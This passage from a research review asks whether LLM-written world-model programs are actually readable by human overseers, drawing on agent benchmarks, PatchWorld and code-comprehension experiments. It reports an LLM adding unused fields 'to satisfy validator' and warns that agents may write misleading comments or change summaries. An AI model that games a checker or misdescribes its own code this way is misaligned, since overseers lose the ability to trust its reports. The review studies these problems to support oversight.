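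Even if the gain is real, a simpler program may not be the cause. The prompts also tell the agent to revisit old screens and test new hypotheses against the recordings, and an agent that spends twice as many tokens studying a game may notice more. Rodionov didn't include a version that received equally long prompts to review the evidence without simplifying the program.

Raising reasoning effort improved the score more than simplification did and used fewer extra tokens. For the executable version with GPT-5.5, going from high to extra high effort added 18.5 points and used 37 percent more tokens. Simplification at high effort added 7.2 points and used 156 percent more tokens.

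The verification version scored highest in all four settings, beating the simplification version by 0.6 to 8.6 points. It's unclear how much of the gain came from exact replay, since the verification version also received the fixed functions, templates and helper programs. Rodionov also didn't test verification without simplification.

The agent sometimes got stuck even when its program reproduced every recorded screen, which a program can do while the agent still misunderstands the goal of the game. In one game, the verification version with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort finished only the first level, although it did far better in the other three settings. In a set of runs that Rodionov discarded after a computer restarted, the verification agent spent 1,008 actions on a level for which the human baseline is 61.

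### English notes against a runnable program

The textual version beat the executable one in three of the four settings, though one of those margins was only 0.6 points. With GPT-5.5, it led by 7.7 points at high effort and 2.8 at extra high effort. Rodionov suggests that maintaining an unconstrained simulator took effort away from solving the game without helping enough to make up for it. With simplification, the executable version scored about as well as the textual one but used more than twice as many tokens.

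The textual agent could still write throwaway scripts, and it could reuse them because its conversation with the LLM continued throughout a game. So the experiment compares maintaining a program to keeping notes and occasionally writing code. It doesn't show that an agent can do without code.

In a follow-up, Rodionov ran only the textual and verification versions with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both versions received some improvements, such as a prompt that told an agent in trouble to look for what it had missed.

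| Effort | Version | Score | Levels unsolved, of 183 | Tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high | Textual | 92.34 | 5 | 32 |
| Extra high | Verification | 98.97 | 0 | 91 |
| Maximum | Textual | 95.97 | 0 | 31 |
| Maximum | Verification | 98.77 | 0 | 103 |

At maximum effort, the textual agent finished every level with 41 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov concludes that, for this model and these games, an agent doesn't need a maintained program, simplification prompts or exact replay. However, the games were public before the model came out, so it may have seen them in training. The agents never learned the name of the benchmark, but a model could recognize a game from its screens. The follow-up also doesn't isolate the effect of simplification.

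These results matter for oversight because, if strong agents play almost as well from English notes, developers will have less reason to build a program that an overseer could inspect. The notes may also seem better to inspect, since anyone can read them. Rodionov tells every agent to record what its model predicts, why it believes this, what the objective is and what it hasn't explained, while a program like WorldCoder's Sokoban model contains only the predictions.

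But an English description can leave out details that a program has to specify. "The key opens the door" leaves open whether the agent still has the key afterwards. In the door program it does, because no line sets `has_key` back to false. A replay check also can't run on English. If the agent keeps both notes and a program, the check tests only the program, so it would miss notes that describe an older version of the rules. An overseer who read only those notes would be reading about a model the agent no longer uses.

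### Repairs that must work on other recordings

The simplification prompts are direct requests for general rules. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a test that general rules are more likely to pass. Its seven text-only environments include an online shop, a simulated household, a maze and the word game Wordle. Much of the state is hidden. For example, the household text may mention a closed drawer but not what is inside.

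The program therefore keeps a belief, its best guess at the current state, and an LLM writes it as five functions:

- `parse_observation` turns the text into structured facts
- `init_belief` creates an empty belief
- `correct_belief` updates the belief after the agent reads new text
- `predict_belief` changes the belief to reflect an action
- `readout_observation` writes the text that the agent should see next

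This division helps readers, who can look for the environment's rules in `predict_belief` and ignore the function that handles wording. It also seems to help the agent. When Bai and colleagues removed the structured state and had the program turn text directly into text, the task completion rate fell by 24.5 percentage points, the largest drop in any of their tests.

The LLM writes its first program from up to 60 recorded steps, chosen so that each kind of action appears with both successes and failures. If the program sees a drawer open and also sees one refuse to open, it needs a condition that separates the two. A separate set of recordings then tests the program, and every error e adds to its score:

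Score = Σ (1 + ¼ · σ(e))

Here σ(e) is a rank for the type of error, higher for a crash than for wrong wording. If a crash had rank 3 and wrong wording rank 1, they would add 1.75 and 1.25 to the score. Lower scores are better, and a program that doesn't load gets a large penalty. In each round, the LLM sees 16 errors and writes several complete replacements. The system accepts the best one only if it improves the score on the whole set, or keeps the score the same with fewer errors. If no candidate qualifies, the search ends. As in the systems described earlier, the score has no term for length or clarity.

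In the maze environment, the first program treated the game as over whenever the text contained the word "Success", which also appears in an example in the opening instructions. The accepted patch made this check stricter and kept the walls in the predicted text when a wall blocked a move. These changes reduced the errors from 127 to 109.

The test is better than WorldCoder's replay check, because a table of the recordings that the LLM started from would do badly on new ones. But the 16 errors come from the same recordings that decide whether the system accepts the repair, so a patch that only added 16 special cases would lower the score and pass. The recordings may also repeat each other. In the maze, 87 percent of the steps in the final test set, which plays no part in the repairs, had an exact match in the first set, so a lookup table would predict most of them. In the online shop, none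 did, so the test should work much better against tables there.

With Qwen3-Coder-480B, the LLM that Bai and colleagues mainly used, the search ran for an average of 6.9 rounds and removed 79 percent of the errors. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it ran for 4 rounds and removed 12 percent. No program became error-free. The longest search with Qwen, for the online shop, took 11 rounds.

### A memory for exact wording

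The programs often got the wording of the next text wrong, so Bai and colleagues made a second version with a memory. The memory stores the text that followed each pair of situation and action in the first set of recordings, unless the same pair led to different texts. When the agent meets a stored pair again, the memory supplies the text. Otherwise, the program writes it.

The experiments measured wording with Token F1, which scores the overlap between the predicted and the real words from 0 to 1. If the real text is "The drawer 1 is open" and the program predicts "The drawer 1 is closed", four of the five words match and the score is 0.8, although the prediction gets the drawer's state wrong, which is what matters here. To test decisions, an LLM proposed up to five actions, and the system added actions offered by the environment, up to a total of eight. Each method predicted the text that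 would follow each action, and an LLM chose an action based on these predictions.

| Method | Token F1 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No world model | – | 74.4% |
| Neural model trained on the recordings | 0.85 | 63.5% |
| LLM as the world model | 0.64 | 75.7% |
| WorldCoder | 0.63 | 64.4% |
| PoE-World | 0.63 | 69.3% |
| PatchWorld | 0.57 | 76.4% |
| PatchWorld with memory | 0.69 | 72.9% |

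The memory raised Token F1 from 0.57 to 0.69 but lowered the share of completed tasks from 76.4 to 72.9 percent. Bai and colleagues see this as a tradeoff between reproducing the text and showing which action is better. The neural model's results support this well, since it reproduced the text best by far but had the fewest completed tasks.

The evidence against the memory itself is weaker. About two-thirds of the drop comes from the maze, where the completion rate fell from 100 to 83.3 percent. All the maze results are multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably six test mazes, and the drop there may come from failing a single maze. In the other environments, the average drop was about 1.3 points. PatchWorld's lead over an agent with no world model is also only 2 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

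The memory does relatively little harm to readability because it leaves the rules unchanged and keeps the memorized text separate. Like the override hook, it puts special cases where an overseer can find them. However, the override hook reports each correction as a problem, while the memory uses its stored answers as the preferred prediction.

### The programs that came out

Bai and colleagues print the final programs, which show some side effects of automatic repair. Their checker reports an error if a program has no place to store hidden facts. In the household program, the LLM added fields called `facts`, `hypotheses`, `frontier` and `hidden_state`, with a comment explaining that they were there "to satisfy validator". The program creates these fields and copies them from step to step, but no rule uses them. The same fields appear in the shop program. A reader would expect `hypotheses`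 to list what the agent suspects, but it is empty.

Some of the rules are also wrong in ways that a careful reader could catch. The BabyAI environment describes each object by its distance from the agent, yet the program for it includes a comment that movement doesn't change the positions of objects. If a box is three steps ahead and the agent moves one step forward, the box should then be two steps ahead. In the shop program, every purchase produces the same copied confirmation page, including the product code and a perfect score of 1.0, so buying the wrong product gets the same predicted score as buying the right one.

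The program for TextCraft, a crafting game, does use its hidden facts. It stores items that the game failed to supply when asked in an accurately named field, `known_unavailable_items`, and predicts that later requests for them will also fail.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no user studies, so their claim of interpretability rests on automatic diagnostics and on programs that people can inspect. They also warn that a program can look interpretable and still contain wrong rules. The shop program is a good example. Someone who had read that one line of it would have known more about its purchases than someone who had seen only its wording score.

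### Nobody counted the lines

Neither the two ARC-AGI-3 studies nor *PatchWorld* reports the length of the programs. Rodionov's simplification experiment therefore shows how the prompts affected the score, but not whether they made the programs simpler. An agent could have responded by shortening its code, moving special cases into data files, or rewriting the English notes and leaving the code mostly unchanged.

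The programs listed in *PatchWorld* range from about a hundred lines for the maze to more than three hundred for the online shop. The shop program also went through more rounds of repair, but the shop has more kinds of pages than the maze has kinds of moves, so the environments alone could explain the difference in length.

The public files from the ARC-AGI-3 runs would let a researcher properly compare the length and cyclomatic complexity of the final programs from the executable and simplification versions, game by game. In 39 of the 100 matched pairs, both agents finished the game, so their programs had to handle the same levels. The other pairs would be misleading, because an agent that gets further has more rules to describe.

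The agents in these two versions chose their own file layout, so before counting, the researcher would have to separate the world model from the planner and from abandoned scripts. The count would also have to include any data files, or an agent could appear to have simplified its model by moving fifty special cases into a table. The reports that the agents had to write after each level could help to trace how a program changed, since they describe the form the model had reached and the hypotheses that turned out to be false. For the verification version, the same files should show how many overrides remained at the end of each game.

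## Experiments on people reading code

Software researchers test how well people understand code by giving them versions of the same function that differ in one respect, such as the names. They then measure how quickly people find an error, or whether they can explain the function or predict its output. Counting a world model's lines and branches would show how long and tangled it is, but not what a person understands after reading it.

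### Words, abbreviations and single letters

*Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, 2017) compared three styles of identifiers, the names of variables and functions. The researchers showed 72 professional C# developers 15-line functions, each with one defect. Every function had a version with full words such as `request`, one with abbreviations such as `rqs`, and one with single letters assigned in alphabetical order. Each developer worked with all three styles, on different functions, and pressed a key when they found the defect.

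One function joins two lists of equal length. The version with words as variable names contains the faulty line `result[index + 1] = second`. It should be `result[index + length] = second`, because the second list has to start where the first one ends. In the version with letters, the faulty line is `e[f + 1] = h`.

The developers found 0.78 defects per minute when names were words, 0.65 when they were abbreviations and 0.66 when they were letters, so words made them about 19 percent faster. The effect size dz, the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the individual gains, was 0.32, which is small to medium. When the defect was a syntax error, such as a missing semicolon, the kind of name made no detectable difference. Words therefore seem to help people understand what code means, but not spot wrong or missing characters.

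The experiment probably understates how much readers lose without meaningful names. Each function began with comments that explained every variable, even in the version with letters, and the developers spent more time on those comments when the names were short. In a program with neither meaningful names nor comments, they would have nothing to look up. Hofmeister and colleagues also excluded people who needed more than three attempts, so the result shows how fast successful readers were, not how many errors people miss.

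A follow-up, *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve* (2018), found a similar advantage for longer descriptive names over short single words. The 88 Java developers found logic defects about 14 percent faster with the longer names, though the effect was clear only for the more experienced developers.

Some single-letter names carry meaning. In *Meaningful Identifier Names*, Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues extracted the variable names from 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found that programmers commonly use several letters besides the `i` in loops. The `x` and `dx` in the door program are names of this kind, and spelling them out would probably help readers less than replacing a single letter with `has_key`.

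### Names that mislead

Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), asked nine professional developers to explain six functions of 15 to 30 lines from widely used Java libraries, with each function's own name replaced by `xxx`. One group saw the original variable names. The other started with single letters, and after giving an answer saw some of the original names, then all of them. The researchers measured the time until the first correct explanation.

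| Function | Minutes with original names | Minutes when starting with letters |
|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 | 7–19 |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 | 12.5–22 |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 | 15–18 |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 | 5–11 |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5–10, two of four answers wrong | 8–12, all correct |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | One wrong answer, one person gave up | About the same time, all correct |

The original names gave a statistically significant advantage in the first three functions. In the last two, people who started with letters in place of the names did better. The function `replaceChars` replaces individual characters, for example every "a" with "x" and every "b" with "y". Its parameters are called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, and two readers concluded within minutes that it replaces one piece of text with another. They kept this belief although the code contradicts it. In `abbreviateMiddle`,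 a variable called `targetSting` (a typo for "string") holds a number.

Good names can also help readers notice details. Everyone who read `reverse` with letters as names overlooked that the range excludes its last position, although the code subtracts 1. They noticed only when they saw the name `endIndexExclusive`.

The readers were nine men from one company, and only a few read each version, so the individual times are rough. But Avidan and Feitelson took the functions from respected libraries and discovered the bad names only during the experiment.

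The published world models also contain misleading names. In WorldCoder's Minigrid program, `check_no_obstacle_between` checks nothing, but a reader who trusts the name will believe that the program checks for obstacles. A reader of *PatchWorld*'s household program may believe that it keeps hypotheses, but it never stores any. If the names were single letters, readers would have to trace the code and might discover these problems. An LLM that writes fluent names for broken code could therefore make an overseer's job harder.

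The developers said in 79 percent of cases that the names of a function's parameters helped them more than the names inside it. The parameters of a transition function are usually named `state` and `action`, which don't describe the game, so readers depend on the names of the entries in the state, such as `locked`.

### Length, nesting and complexity scores

These experiments provide little evidence about long programs, partly because the researchers removed functions that were too difficult. Avidan and Feitelson started with twelve functions of up to 30 lines and, after a trial run, dropped the long ones with many variables because they were too hard to follow. Hofmeister and colleagues dropped five of their eleven functions because they were too hard or because people's times varied too much.

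Nesting is easier to study, since it can vary within a short function. Cyclomatic complexity ignores it, so three simple `if` statements give a function a score of 4 whether they stand one after another or inside each other. A newer measure, Cognitive Complexity, adds a penalty for each level of nesting, so three statements in a row score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while three nested ones score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. This matches the intuition that a reader of the innermost line has to keep all three conditions in mind.

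*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* compared cognitive complexity scores with about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 pieces of code from earlier studies. People took longer to understand code with higher scores and rated it as harder. But the results were mixed on whether higher scores went with fewer correct answers about the code. So the score gives a rough idea of how much effort a world model will take to read, but a low score is weak evidence that an overseer will understand it correctly.

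None of the experiments described here varied duplication, so we can't use them to estimate how the greater verbosity of agents' code, compared with human code, affects reading time or the number of errors missed. A reader can probably skim near-identical branches quickly, but may then miss the one that differs.

### Predicting what model-written code does

*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li et al., 2025) tested how well beginners understand Python functions written by an LLM, Code Llama. The participants were 32 students who had taken one programming course. In each of five tasks, they read a description of a problem and predicted the correct outputs for three inputs. Then they saw Code Llama's function for the same problem and predicted what it would return for the same inputs. Half of the functions had bugs, and the researchers told the students that bugs were possible.

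The students got all three predictions right for 59 percent of the descriptions but only 32.5 percent of the functions. They did significantly worse on functions with bugs. One buggy function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and sort the results, but it reversed the words again at the end. Given "cab" and "bad", it returned "cab" and "bad" instead of "bac" and "dab". A student who remembered the task and skimmed the code would predict "bac" and "dab".

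Of the 32 students, 29 at least once gave the output a function was meant to return rather than what it actually returned. Zi and colleagues suggest that the students assumed the code was correct.

An overseer who knows a game well could make the same mistake with a world model by predicting what the game would do instead of what the program does. Overseers need to know the game to notice missing rules, but that knowledge may make wrong rules easier to overlook. Sokoban's familiar rules may have helped WorldCoder's program look understandable in this way.

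The experiment found no significant effect of comments or of loops and recursion on the students' success, though with 160 answers it could have missed a modest one. Unfamiliar Python features were a larger obstacle, since 18 of the 32 students said they had met some they didn't know, such as `word[::-1]` for reversing a word. Professionals would know these features. The experiment also had no human-written functions for comparison, so it can't show whether the LLM's code was harder to read than a person's.

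### Finding errors in unfamiliar code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, studied how familiarity with code affects its readers. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one Java function without help and another with an LLM chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three functions, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and asked the participants to find them. The participants had not seen a solution to the third function before.

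| Function | Errors found | Average time | Estimated seconds per error found | Markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 | 2.4% |
| Written with an LLM | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 | 12.7% |

The estimates in the fourth column adjust for participants' experience and other factors. By these estimates, people needed 2.7 times as long per error in unfamiliar code as in their own. The gap between code written alone and code written with the LLM was smaller and only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Part of the advantage of having written the code came from memory, since participants said they remembered the original for 59 percent of the errors they found in their own code.

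Most overseers of a world model would be like the readers in the last row, because an agent writes the program without them. Those readers missed a third of the errors, even though they had only one short function to check and a description of what it should do.

The experiment doesn't compare human style with LLM style. An LLM wrote the unfamiliar function for two of the three tasks, and the third function came from a Java library. One participant said human-written code was easier to understand and gave as an example an unfamiliar function that an LLM had written.

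*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing the code itself. In its experiment with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers, one group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. A second group then extended the resulting code without AI. The second group's speed and code quality did not differ significantly between code written with the assistant and code written without it.

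This is good news for code that a developer writes with an assistant, but a world-model agent has no developer to decide what to keep. Borg and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and call for new experiments with agents. Their participants also made only one round of changes, whereas the agents in *SlopCodeBench* produced their worst code after many rounds.

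### Ratings and confidence

Asking people how readable a program is takes much less effort than testing how well they understand it, but their answers depend on more than the code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. For each engineer, the researchers randomly labeled each piece as written by a junior or a very senior engineer, and as written with or without AI.

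The AI label had no detectable effect, perhaps because nearly all the engineers used AI to write code themselves. But the engineers rated identical code as less readable when the label named a junior author (coefficient −0.14, p = 0.019). They also rated it as less secure and lower in quality. The effect is small. A label such as "interpretable by design" might also affect how readers rate a world model, though the experiment didn't test one.

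People's ratings of their own understanding are more informative. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, each additional point on a five-point scale was associated with about 20 percent less time per error. But 18 of 33 participants gave the same rating to code they had written alone and code they had written with the LLM, so the ratings were too coarse to show most of the difference in performance.

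*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 professional reviewers about pull requests (proposed changes to a program) and found that they initially trusted AI-written ones much less. This distrust could make reviewers read more carefully or make them reject good code, and a survey of attitudes can't show which happens. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of whether reviewers trust AI-written changes too much and whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

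### Reading programs that control agents

The experiments closest to world models use policies, which choose the agent's action in a given state. Researchers have written policies as programs for years and often call them interpretable, as the builders of world models do with theirs.

Early papers on programmatic policies mostly relied on argument to show that their programs were readable. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes interpretability as a quality that "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments" and calls its policies human-readable "by construction". *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) reports an experiment in which people without expertise read flawed policies and edited them to improve the agent's performance. This tests understanding, because an edit based on a misreading is unlikely to help.

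A later study, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), instead asked 19 AI experts which of four types of policy they found most interpretable. The experts were told that they didn't have to read the policies carefully, so their answers reflect how interpretable each format looked.

Prediction tasks are a better test. In the human study for *ReShap* (2026), participants see a state from an Atari game and an interpretable policy, and predict the agent's next action. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses the same design. Participants in both studies also rate how much they trust the agent, separately from the prediction task. Some recent work still omits human studies. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), for example, calls its programmatic policies more interpretable than neural ones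 and leaves studies with people to future work.

No published experiment appears to have had people read a Python world model and then predict its behavior, so the claim that these programs are interpretable remains untested on readers. The annotators who corrected the PDDL models are only a partial exception.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to set up. Participants would receive a world model, a state and an action, and predict the next state the program returns. In a second task, they would judge whether that state is correct for the real game. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) define the verifiability of an agent's output as the expected agreement between human judgments and the truth. This definition fits the second task.

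If a program is right on 95 of 100 test cases, a participant who approves every prediction without reading the code is correct 95 percent of the time. A fair test would therefore include about as many wrong predictions as right ones, and would report separately how often people catch the wrong ones.

### Language models as readers

Studies with people are expensive, so some researchers replace them with automatic tests. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) evaluates policies without human participants and reports conclusions similar to those of user studies. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) uses LLMs as readers. One LLM explains a program in ordinary language, and another rebuilds the program from the explanation. The original program gets a higher score when the rebuilt one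 behaves more like it.

The test included 20 programs that play a strategy game. The researchers had each original program and its rebuilt version play the same ten opponents and measured, among other things, whether they chose the same actions. If the explanation left out an important rule, the rebuilt program should play differently from the original.

A test like this can cheaply compare many programs, or versions of one program, and show whether a reader can put a program's rules into words. It can't show how long a person would take or whether they would lose track halfway through. An LLM can take in thousands of lines at once, and it may recognize a known game and fill in rules that the program lacks, so a flawed program could get a good explanation. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), which tests how much LLMs rely on names, does not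 claim that people and models understand code in categorically different ways, but similarity would still have to be shown for each task.

Rebuilding a program from an explanation also doesn't test whether the original program matches the game. If the program for the chess variant leaves out the tiebreak, someone working from a perfect explanation of it would leave out the tiebreak too.

### A hundred lines and four thousand

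The experiments on names and planted errors used single functions, mostly of 15 to 30 lines. They support the conclusions that, in a world model of that size, descriptive names speed up readers who look for errors, wrong names can leave them with a false belief, and people new to the code miss a substantial share of its errors. Applying these findings to a program of 100 lines is a moderate extrapolation, and to one of 4,000 lines a very large one.

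In the experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues, developers took a median of 84 seconds to find a defect in 15 lines of code with full-word names. If time grew in proportion to length, 100 lines would take roughly nine minutes and 4,000 lines more than six hours. The estimate for 4,000 lines is probably too low, because the developers knew that there was exactly one defect and that each function stood alone. The predictions of PoE-World's long model depend on how hundreds of functions and their weights combine.

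The chance of finding every error also falls quickly as the number of errors grows. Suppose a reader has a two-thirds chance of finding each error, close to the result for unfamiliar code in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues. If the short program has two errors and the long one has ten, the reader has a 44 percent chance of finding all the errors in the short program and a 2 percent chance in the long one. A second independent reader would raise these chances to 79 and 31 percent. The numbers of errors are invented, and a second reader would probably help less than this because real readers tend to overlook the same things.

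Planted errors are also easier to find than the errors that matter most in a world model. The participants had a description of the correct behavior, and every error was in a visible line. When a world model omits a rule, there is no incorrect line to find, and someone checking a model of an unfamiliar game may have no description to compare it with.

An overseer deciding only whether to reject a program needs to find just one serious error, such as the flying player in the short model of Montezuma's Revenge.

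If a tool listed only the experts that apply in a given situation, an overseer of the long model might have to read about 60 lines, roughly twice the length of the longest functions in these experiments. People could plausibly read that much, but whether they could then predict the combined result is also untested.

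## How much of the readability comes from names and familiar ideas

The door program may be easy to read because its structure follows the rules of the game. The game has one rule about locked doors, and the program has one branch for it. If this is why it is easy to read, anyone who traces the branches can learn the game, whatever the variables are called.

The program may also be easy to read because the LLM writes in a human style, with names like `has_key`, short comments and familiar objects such as keys and doors. If this explains the readability, a program with wrong rules will be as easy to read as one with the right rules.

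Both explanations are probably partly true. Tang and colleagues list two corresponding advantages of code: people can inspect what the system knows, and the LLM's prior knowledge of the world can shape the program. These advantages can conflict, because a person who inspects the program may be reading what the LLM already believed about similar games rather than what the agent learned from this one.

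### Rules borrowed from other games

WorldCoder's Sokoban program can't show which explanation is right. Its movement rules are clear and correct, but as Tang and colleagues note, GPT-4 had probably seen descriptions of the game in its training data, so it could have written much of the program from memory. ReAct played badly with the same knowledge available, but that doesn't rule out memory, because writing down the rules is much easier than solving the puzzles. Unfamiliar games are a better test. When Aguilar Martín gave LLMs recordings without written rules, none of the programs they wrote for the two unfamiliar games even matched the recordings.

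WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge includes bullets, which are a clearer case of an invented rule because the player in that game can't shoot. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that such inventions survive because WorldCoder can't reduce the influence of one faulty part of a program, whereas PoE-World can lower an expert's weight. They don't explain where the idea of bullets came from, but the name of a button may have contributed. The standard Atari interface labels the joystick button FIRE, although it makes the player jump in Montezuma's Revenge. A rule about bullets is easy to read, and someone who has never seen the game would have no reason to doubt it.

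WorldCoder's goal constraint, which led the LLM to guess how keys work, can also make it invent rewards. In an example by Tang and colleagues, the agent must open a door with a key, and the program may reward it for touching the key although the game doesn't. This reward makes the agent look for the key, but an overseer who reads the program sees a rule that the LLM guessed.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 games, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Sokoban, Breakout, Pong and Minigrid. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recorded runs by the two models. The ARC Prize team wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents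 compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

A model can win a level with a wrong theory. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the theory that a click teleports the character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but the model kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered.

The analysis covers what the models wrote while reasoning, not world-model programs. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* points out that the analysis doesn't show whether an agent would avoid these mistakes by maintaining a program it can test. The models also did very badly in the setup analyzed, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on hidden games. GPT-5.5 did far better in Rodionov's agents, though on the easier public games. Better agents may therefore borrow fewer wrong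 ideas, or drop them sooner. But if an agent did write its mistaken Breakout theory as code, the program would have a `paddle`, a `ball` and some `bricks`, and it could be very easy to read.

### What language models do when the names change

Researchers test how much LLMs rely on names by changing the names in a program without changing its behavior. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to summarize a Python class that implements Minesweeper, which is close to a small code world model. With names like `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`, GPT-4o recognized the game and explained how a player wins. After the researchers replaced the names, it described the code line by line as updates to a grid and never identified the game.

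They repeated this with four LLMs and two collections of code, one of Python classes with descriptive names and one of solutions to programming puzzles, where half the variable names have about two letters or fewer. GPT-4o graded each summary from 0 to 100.

| Model | Classes, original names | Classes, names replaced | Puzzles, original names | Puzzles, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
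| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Summaries of classes lost 11 to 29 points, while summaries of puzzle solutions barely changed. Published world models have descriptive names, so they resemble the classes more than the puzzle solutions. All four LLMs also lost more points on summaries of whole classes than of single methods, which suggests that names matter more as code gets longer.

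The grades may make the loss look larger than it is, because GPT-4o compared each summary with a reference text. An accurate description of the Minesweeper code that never mentions Minesweeper would get a low grade, even though someone could use it to predict what the program does.

Predicting a program's output should be possible without good names, since the names don't affect the result. Le, Pham and colleagues tested this on 37 classes and 96 puzzle solutions with many branches. These are the average percentages of correct predictions across the four LLMs:

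| Names in the code | Classes | Puzzle solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85 | 90 |
| Placeholders such as `var1` | 81 | 83 |
| Terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine | 83 | 81 |
| Names that suggest the wrong behavior | 81 | 87 |
| Names that look almost identical | 76 | 76 |

The LLMs lost 4 to 7 points when placeholders replaced descriptive names, so they kept most of their ability to predict outputs. Names that look almost identical lowered scores the most, although they don't suggest anything false. Part of the loss therefore comes from mixing up variables, not from missing or misleading meaning. The small differences for classes are uncertain because a single class changes the score by 2.7 points.

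Familiar names also seem to trigger memorized answers. The researchers gave the programs new inputs and counted how often an LLM returned the old output from the published collection. Llama 4 Maverick did this for nine puzzle solutions with their original names, five with look-alike names and three with misleading names. An LLM that reads a program for a well-known game could also answer from memory.

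Another experiment, in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), compares LLMs with people on 20 functions of fewer than 15 lines. In an earlier study, 50 computer science students had predicted the functions' outputs. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Reader | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40 | 39 | 38 |
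| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64 | 64 | 52 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45 | 44 | 34 |

Uninformative names had almost no effect on scores, which supports the explanation that very short functions are readable because of their structure. Misleading names lowered the two LLMs' scores by 11 or 12 points but made little difference to the students. The five other LLMs got at most 16 percent right even with the original names, so their results can't show much about the effect of naming.

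The most experienced students scored 56 percent with misleading names and 40 percent with the originals. The researchers take this as a sign that experts rely on structure. They may be right, but judging by the percentages, these students gave only about 27 answers for the misleading versions. The LLMs were also small, and the larger one lost 20 points on JavaScript functions but only 5 on Python ones.

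*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* tested LLMs on functions whose variables had been renamed with names from an unrelated function. Several LLMs, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, often gave answers that fit the function the names came from. Special prompts and additional training did not remove the effect. It was smaller when the LLM could find the answer in nearby code without the name, for example when working out a variable's type.

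A good name can also let a reader predict what code does without reading it. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes an LLM that was asked to predict the output of a Java method named `binomialCoefficient`. The LLM recognized the name and used the mathematical formula instead of tracing the code. This works as long as the name is accurate and the method has no bugs.

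### Comments that no longer match the code

False comments can lower LLMs' accuracy in predicting what code does more than removing names does. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 17 LLMs predict the outputs of 1,279 programs. Replacing the names with placeholders lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points on short artificial programs, whose functions already had generic names, and by 8.2 points on solutions written by people. Inserting comments that contradict the code lowered it by 12 points on the artificial programs and 16 points on the solutions written by people.

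The LLMs in that comparison, which date from 2024 and early 2025, had to answer without reasoning first. False comments misled them less when they could reason step by step, and specialized reasoning models did better still under most of the changes. But these models used two to three times as many tokens to resolve the contradictions.

The researchers inserted these false comments on purpose, but comments also become false by accident when someone changes the code below them. According to *CCISolver* (2025), which presents a tool that finds and repairs mismatched comments, the largest study of how code and comments change together found developers both introducing and fixing mismatches. Coding agents may create more mismatches. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents describe their own changes without human oversight and could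 therefore produce misleading explanations on a large scale. The paper is about the summaries attached to changes, but agents also write comments inside the code.

World models are likely to have this problem because agents patch them so often. Suppose the agent with the locked door finds out that the door opens after ten moves, whether or not the agent has the key. The LLM adds a move counter and changes one line of the door branch:

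```python
    # A locked door opens only for an agent that holds the key.
    if target == state["door"] and state["locked"]:
        if state["moves_made"] < 10:
            return next_state
```

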